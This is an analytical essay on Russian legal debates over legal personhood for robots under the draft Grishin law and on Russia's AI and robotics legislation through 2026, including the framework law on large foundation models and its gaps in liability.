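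They pass over the Grishin law quickly because they think its robot-agents are simple. They reason that since a robot-agent's sole purpose is to make deals, the drafters must have meant the fairly basic trading programs that businesses have used for decades. They are right that a robot-agent need not be clever or able to learn, but the draft excludes pure software, so the drafters cannot have meant these programs. A robot-agent might be a delivery robot that buys its own spare parts and can also collide with people, which is why the draft needs rules on dangerous activities.

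The mistake is understandable because, as Vasiliev and his co-authors report in *Ethical and legal aspects of the use of artificial intelligence*, Naumov and Arkhipov elsewhere gave trading through internet bots as a reason for making robots legal persons. Naumov and Arkhipov's own draft law would not have covered those bots.

### Whether a person needs a will

According to Anisimov, most Russian scholars think that giving robots legal personality is neither possible nor advisable under present conditions. Many of them point to mental capacities that robots lack. Amelin and colleagues cite Gracheva and Aryamov, who require consciousness and an independent will, and Karlash, who requires the capacity for pain, empathy and moral judgement. Ponomareva adds that a robot cannot bear legal responsibility because it has no interests and cannot feel guilt. Gadzhiev's own court was divided. Its chairman,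 Valery Zorkin, said in a speech quoted by Uvarkin that legal doctrine has always tied the person to will and interest, and that without them AI cannot be a subject of law in any sense.

Guilt is the weakest of these requirements, since Article 1079 makes possessors liable without it. Consciousness cannot be necessary for every legal person either, because, as Vasiliev and colleagues observe, small children, people with severe mental illness and companies all keep their legal personality without it. The requirement of interests is harder to dismiss. Anisimov argues that the law creates persons largely to protect their interests, and that every interest in a robot's work belongs to its developer, its user or society. A supporter of legal personality for robots could reply that a company's interests also belong to people, but would then have to say whose interests the robot's personality would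 serve.

Uvarkin gives the most careful version of the argument from will. He writes that a company has a will because its organs form one and its decisions ultimately come from people, which would not be true of a robot that decided for itself. He also does not accept that a machine's ability to work unsupervised amounts to a will. In 2017 two Facebook chatbots negotiating with each other developed their own language, but they were still carrying out the task their developers had set. He thinks refusing the task could have been a sign of autonomy.

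This is a poor test. Chatbots now refuse requests every day. Uvarkin could reply that their developers trained them to, but the same could be said of anything a machine might do, so no behaviour could count as evidence of a will.

Will is only part of his argument. He also asks what purpose a robot person would serve and whether society needs it, which is nearly the same question that Gadzhiev and Voinikanis ask. He answers that a company can already do anything a robot person could. It can own the robot, make contracts through it and keep its property separate from its founders'. The only purpose he finds left for a robot person is to be liable in place of the people who built and ran it.

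### Who would escape liability

Lebreton's fear that legal personality for robots would let makers and owners escape liability is common among Russian critics. Vasiliev and colleagues share it, and Anisimov warns of a "digital scapegoat" with no assets. The Grishin law only partly supports this fear. It would have shielded owners and possessors from contract debts and probably from some injury claims, but developers and manufacturers would have been worse off under it.

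Supporters of legal personhood for robots usually answer this objection by proposing a fund. Amelin and colleagues propose a separate fund for each robot or series, with the amount based on what the robot can physically do and where it works. The manufacturer or owner could not switch the robot on until the fund had the required money, and would have to top it up after each payout. The Grishin law required no minimum property, so a rule like this would have fixed one of its worst faults. Amelin and colleagues admit that a robot that owns a fund may also need the power to spend it and then to earn more, in a "chain reaction" that would draw it into ever more legal relationships.

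But a robot does not have to own the fund. Car insurance pays crash victims without making the car a legal person. Anisimov reports the argument that a victim could sue the robot instead of working out who was to blame. That would be convenient, but a legislature could achieve much the same by letting victims claim directly from the insurer.

The case for the robot-agent is stronger for contracts. Uvarkin is right that an owner can already limit his risk by putting the robot into a company, so a robot-agent would give him little extra protection from contract debts. But it would save him from having to form a company for every robot and find a human director to act for it. Anisimov opposes robot persons for now, but he expects businesses may ask for something similar once AI can trade faster and better without a permanent human representative. He would consider a limited status in which robots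 took part in transactions under human supervision, like a ward under a guardian. That is close to what Arkhipov and Naumov proposed, although his examples of AI already at work are programs that trade on exchanges and manage investments, which the Grishin law would have excluded.

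## What Russia legislated between 2017 and 2026

Arkhipov and Naumov ended their 2017 paper with a four-stage plan for legislation. The state would first settle its priorities and adopt a concept for developing Russian robotics, including a part on law. Parliament would then pass a framework law, perhaps called "On Robotics in the Russian Federation". It would classify robots, set out the duties of manufacturers, sellers, possessors and users, establish how to register models, and give criteria for treating a robot as a source of increased danger. In the third stage, a package of amendments would add the new rules to the Civil Code, the Criminal Code, the Code of Administrative Offences and laws on particular fields, such as road safety and health care. Finally, ministries would revise their own regulations. Arkhipov and Naumov considered this last stage extremely important because it turns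 general rules into working procedures.

Russia broadly completed the first stage, though with AI ahead of robotics, and then departed from the plan:

| Stage | What the plan called for | What Russia had by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A state concept for robotics | A national AI strategy (2019) and a concept for regulating AI and robotics (2020) |
| 2 | A framework law on robotics | A framework law on large AI models (2026), but none on robotics |
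| 3 | Amendments to codes and sector laws | Temporary legal experiments, and a bill on driverless transport still in preparation |
| 4 | Changes to subordinate rules | A broad mandate for the government to write regulations under the 2026 law |

There is no evidence that the Grishin law caused any of these steps. The government might well have begun with a strategy even if it had never heard of the law.

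### A concept that favoured experiments

Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin approved the *Concept for the Development of Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Technologies until 2024* on 19 August 2020. Its priority was to stimulate the technology. Restrictions were to require an objectively high risk of harm, not merely the use of AI or robots. The government also wrote that Russia, unlike a number of other countries, had no special legislation for AI and robotics. This was slightly out of date, since a law on an AI experiment in Moscow had taken effect on 1 July.

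Two of the concept's ethical principles resemble the ban on harmful functions in Article 138 of the Grishin law. One is that developers should not knowingly create AI systems whose use breaks the law. The other is to limit systems that can harm people purposefully and on their own initiative. This second principle goes further than Article 138 because it covers systems that can cause such harm even if nobody designed them to. The concept guides the officials who write the rules but does not bind manufacturers.

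The government was more cautious on liability than Arkhipov and Naumov. It concluded that the state of the technology required only gradual refinement of the rules, not radical changes. Officials were to work out who should be liable for highly autonomous systems and whether to adjust the rules on liability without fault. They were also to consider insurance and compensation funds, two of the options the European Parliament had listed in 2017.

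The concept's main practical tool was the experimental legal regime, or "regulatory sandbox", in which the state relaxes particular rules for certain participants for a limited time. The government wanted such regimes in as many industries as possible, and named medical robots and transport among the candidates. Rules that worked could then become part of ordinary legislation. Russia had adopted a general statute on these regimes, Federal Law No. 258-FZ, on 31 July 2020, less than three weeks before the concept.

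Amendments of July 2024 require participants who use AI in an experiment to insure their liability for injuries and property damage. They also require a commission to investigate the circumstances when AI causes harm. In this respect, a pedestrian hit by an experimental robot is better off than under the Grishin law, which would have required neither insurance nor any minimum property.

Arkhipov and Naumov wanted general categories to come first and rules for particular industries afterwards. Sandboxes reverse that order by starting with one industry and leaving the categories for later. This addresses Balkin's warning about mistaking a technology's present uses for its essence fairly well, since a rule that turns out badly can expire with the experiment. However, a sandbox doesn't make the law any clearer for anyone outside it.

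### A rival draft and a turn from robots to AI

The lack of a framework law prompted another private draft. *Draft of a Federal Law "On circulation of robots and their components (modules)"* (Begishev, 2021) proposed a separate statute instead of amendments to the Civil Code. Its abstract lists nearly everything that can be done with a robot, from development, testing and sale to repair, storage, withdrawal and destruction, as well as import and export. The list closely resembles the definition of the circulation of weapons and their main parts in Russia's law on weapons.

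This approach treats a robot as an object that the state should monitor from manufacture to disposal. Arkhipov and Naumov's printed articles are mostly about robots that make contracts, and contain almost nothing on who may build, store, import or scrap a robot. Begishev's scope is therefore closer to their second stage, which was to cover manufacturers and sellers. But controls that suit a rifle would be excessive for a robot vacuum cleaner, so how well such a law worked would depend heavily on how it sorted robots by risk.

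Arkhipov and Naumov meanwhile published papers on the legal definition of AI in 2021 and 2022. Naumov was also one of the four leaders of *Legal Aspects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a report by the Higher School of Economics, a university in Moscow. The report grew out of research done in 2020 by the university's Institute of Law of the Digital Environment.

AI was a broader subject than robotics, and in one way harder to define. The Grishin law could exclude trading programs by requiring a device, which a court can usually recognize by sight. A definition of AI has to cover both trading programs and delivery robots, so it needs another test.

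### From the March bill to the July law

On 18 March 2026, a bill appeared that would have regulated AI in general. According to BGP Litigation's *The AI Law in Russia* (2026), it covered the whole cycle of developing, introducing and using AI systems, and was the first Russian bill to go beyond separate questions about AI. According to KKMP, another law firm, the bill created four roles, each with its own duties: the developer of a model, the operator of a system, the owner of a service and the user.

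One company could have more than one role. On KKMP's interpretation, a bank that built a chatbot on another firm's model would be an operator, and would also become a service owner by opening the chatbot to customers. The Grishin law left open how to divide liability among several firms. Separate duties for each role could have helped, because a court can divide liability more easily if it knows what each firm was supposed to do.

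The law that parliament passed in July no longer uses the four roles to allocate liability. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an update from Arkhipov's present firm, treats the March bill as the original version of that law. The president's council on civil legislation had objected that parts of the March text contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. Denuo reports that the drafters then removed the provisions on liability, the ban on cross-border AI and the category of "trusted models". www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) adds that they dropped compulsory labelling of AI content and left liability and copyright to later regulations.

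The State Duma, the lower house, received the new version on 25 June as bill No. 1271570-8, on support for AI development, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*. It held the second and third readings on 8 July and passed the bill that day. The upper house approved it on 17 July, according to Vesti (2026). President Vladimir Putin signed it, and the official portal published it on 26 July under the number 0001202607260003. *Parlamentskaya Gazeta* (2026), parliament's newspaper, cites that publication as its source.

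Arkhipov and Naumov had warned in 2017 that a state that waits until it feels the need to legislate will have to do so in a hurry. The AI law spent thirteen days in the Duma, which fits that warning fairly well, although lawyers had been able to discuss the longer version since March. In the State Duma's *Law on the development of AI technologies in Russia adopted* (2026), the Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, called it a framework law for which the government would write the regulations. He said that the Duma must return to the main provisions before the end of the year.

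The law took effect on 1 September 2026, except for provisions with their own start dates, as the text quoted in Prime's *Provisions on AI regulation take effect in Russia on 1 September* (2026) shows. *Parlamentskaya Gazeta* wrote that most of it would start on 1 March 2027, which is the wrong default date but close to what happens in practice. The rules on developers, labelling and the two favoured classes of Russian models all start that March, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026).

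### What the 2026 law regulates

The Moskva news agency (2026) gives the law's definition of AI almost in full. The law defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions and, on particular tasks, achieve results comparable to or better than those of human intellectual activity. The functions include improving independently, becoming more accurate by analysing new data, and finding solutions without a preset algorithm. The wording is close to that of the 2019 strategy, and the 2020 law on the Moscow experiment already contained a version of it, although the Duma presented it as a basic definition new to Russian legislation.

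The 2026 law counts a system as AI only if its results are comparable to a person's, so a delivery robot that often gets lost might not qualify until someone fixes its software. The Grishin law would have classed the same machine as a robot however badly it performed, as long as it worked without full human control.

This definition matters little in practice, because the law covers only "large foundation models". Such a model is a computer program with at least a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It must also perform intellectual tasks at a human level or above, handle many different tasks, and serve as a basis for other software. LINUX.ORG.RU (2026), a forum for software developers, pointed out that a model with 1.5 billion parameters could fall under the law, while one with half a billion would not. In *Kirill Chernovol commented on the adoption of the AI law in Russia*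 (2026), the Gaidar Institute, an economic research centre in Moscow, cites an estimate that large foundation models make up about 17.2% of the world AI market.

Most robots' software is outside the law for the same reason. A program that only steers a delivery robot does not qualify, even with several billion parameters, because it does one job. Denuo also places computer vision and narrow applied algorithms outside the law. If the robot takes spoken orders through a general language model, the law applies to that model but not to the robot itself. The Grishin law, which required a physical device, had almost the opposite scope.

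The law mainly supports Russian developers. A Russian-controlled company must carry out every stage of a "sovereign" model's development itself, while a "national" model may include foreign components under an open-source licence. Both must run in Russian-owned data centres in Russia and pass a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Their developers become eligible for state support and access to government data. They may also train these models on copyrighted works that they obtained lawfully or that are freely accessible.

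The government may reserve certain uses for sovereign and national models. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) mentions government information systems as one of the sensitive areas. Systems that already use other large models on 1 March 2027 will be exempt until 1 September 2032 if their data stays in Russia, according to Thotahewage and Tarasenko's *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (2026).

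The government will also decide how to register sovereign and national models. As with the Grishin law's register of robot-agents, registration is voluntary for the developer or manufacturer and brings advantages. But registration under the Grishin law could have led to legal capacity for the machine itself, whereas the 2026 law gives the advantages to the company that made the model.

### Liability and the neural network that "has the right"

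The 2026 law does not settle who pays when AI causes harm. The Gaidar Institute lists this among the law's unsolved issues, along with its lack of risk levels despite its stated risk-based approach. LINUX.ORG.RU describes Article 11, on liability for violations, as a purely general clause. According to Prime, developers of sovereign and national models may insure their liability for harm but are not required to. In sandboxes, by contrast, insurance is compulsory.

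In an article by Kulikov and Kapranov (2026) for the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, Roman Mezentsev, an IT and banking expert, explained what the rules lack. He wanted them to establish who should pay when somebody loses money by relying on made-up information in a model's output: the user, the company that introduced the model or its developer. He also wanted bank customers to have a right to ask a human to review an AI's credit decision.

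Kulikov and Kapranov open the same article with a joke that a neural network is no longer a "trembling creature" in a smartphone but "has the right". The phrases allude to Raskolnikov, the murderer in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, who asks himself which of the two he is. The joke does not describe a legal status. The developer of a large model must be a company or an individual entrepreneur, and Denuo, Pepeliaev Group, and Thotahewage and Tarasenko report nothing in the law that would make a model or a robot a person. In Kulikov and Kapranov's own playful summary, later rules will settle what robots have a right to and who will answer for their "pranks".

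Later regulations could not create a robot-agent. Under Article 3 of the Civil Code, the code prevails over a government decree that contradicts it. The government can set technical requirements for AI, but it cannot use a decree to release a car's possessor from liability under Article 1079 or to add a new kind of person to the code. Parliament would have to pass another law to do either. This is a serious weakness in the decision to leave liability to later regulations, and one reason Arkhipov and Naumov were right to put amendments to the codes before changes to subordinate rules. Russia has gone almost directly from their second stage to their fourth. Thotahewage and Tarasenko expected the first regulations under the new law in autumn 2026.

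### Driverless vehicles and the missing robotics law

A bill on driverless transport would belong to the third stage. RAPSI (2026), a legal news agency, reported on 30 October that senators and the Ministry of Transport were still working on it. Artem Sheikin, a senior member of the upper house's committee on constitutional legislation, said that the bill should set clear rules and, above all, let companies plan their investments years ahead. Companies cannot easily plan that far ahead under a temporary experiment.

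Nine years after Arkhipov and Naumov cited a fatal Tesla crash as a reason to legislate, Russia was still drafting its law on driverless vehicles. Victims of such crashes can already claim against the vehicle's possessor under Article 1079. The bill could specify who counts as the driver, or how the possessor can recover money from a manufacturer whose software failed. Neither rule would require a general definition of a robot.

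Small delivery robots are harder to classify, because they might not count as vehicles under a transport law and their steering programs are too specialised for the law on large models. If one of them knocks somebody down, a court has to decide for itself whether a slow, light machine is a source of increased danger. Arkhipov and Naumov wanted the framework law on robotics to set the criteria for that decision.
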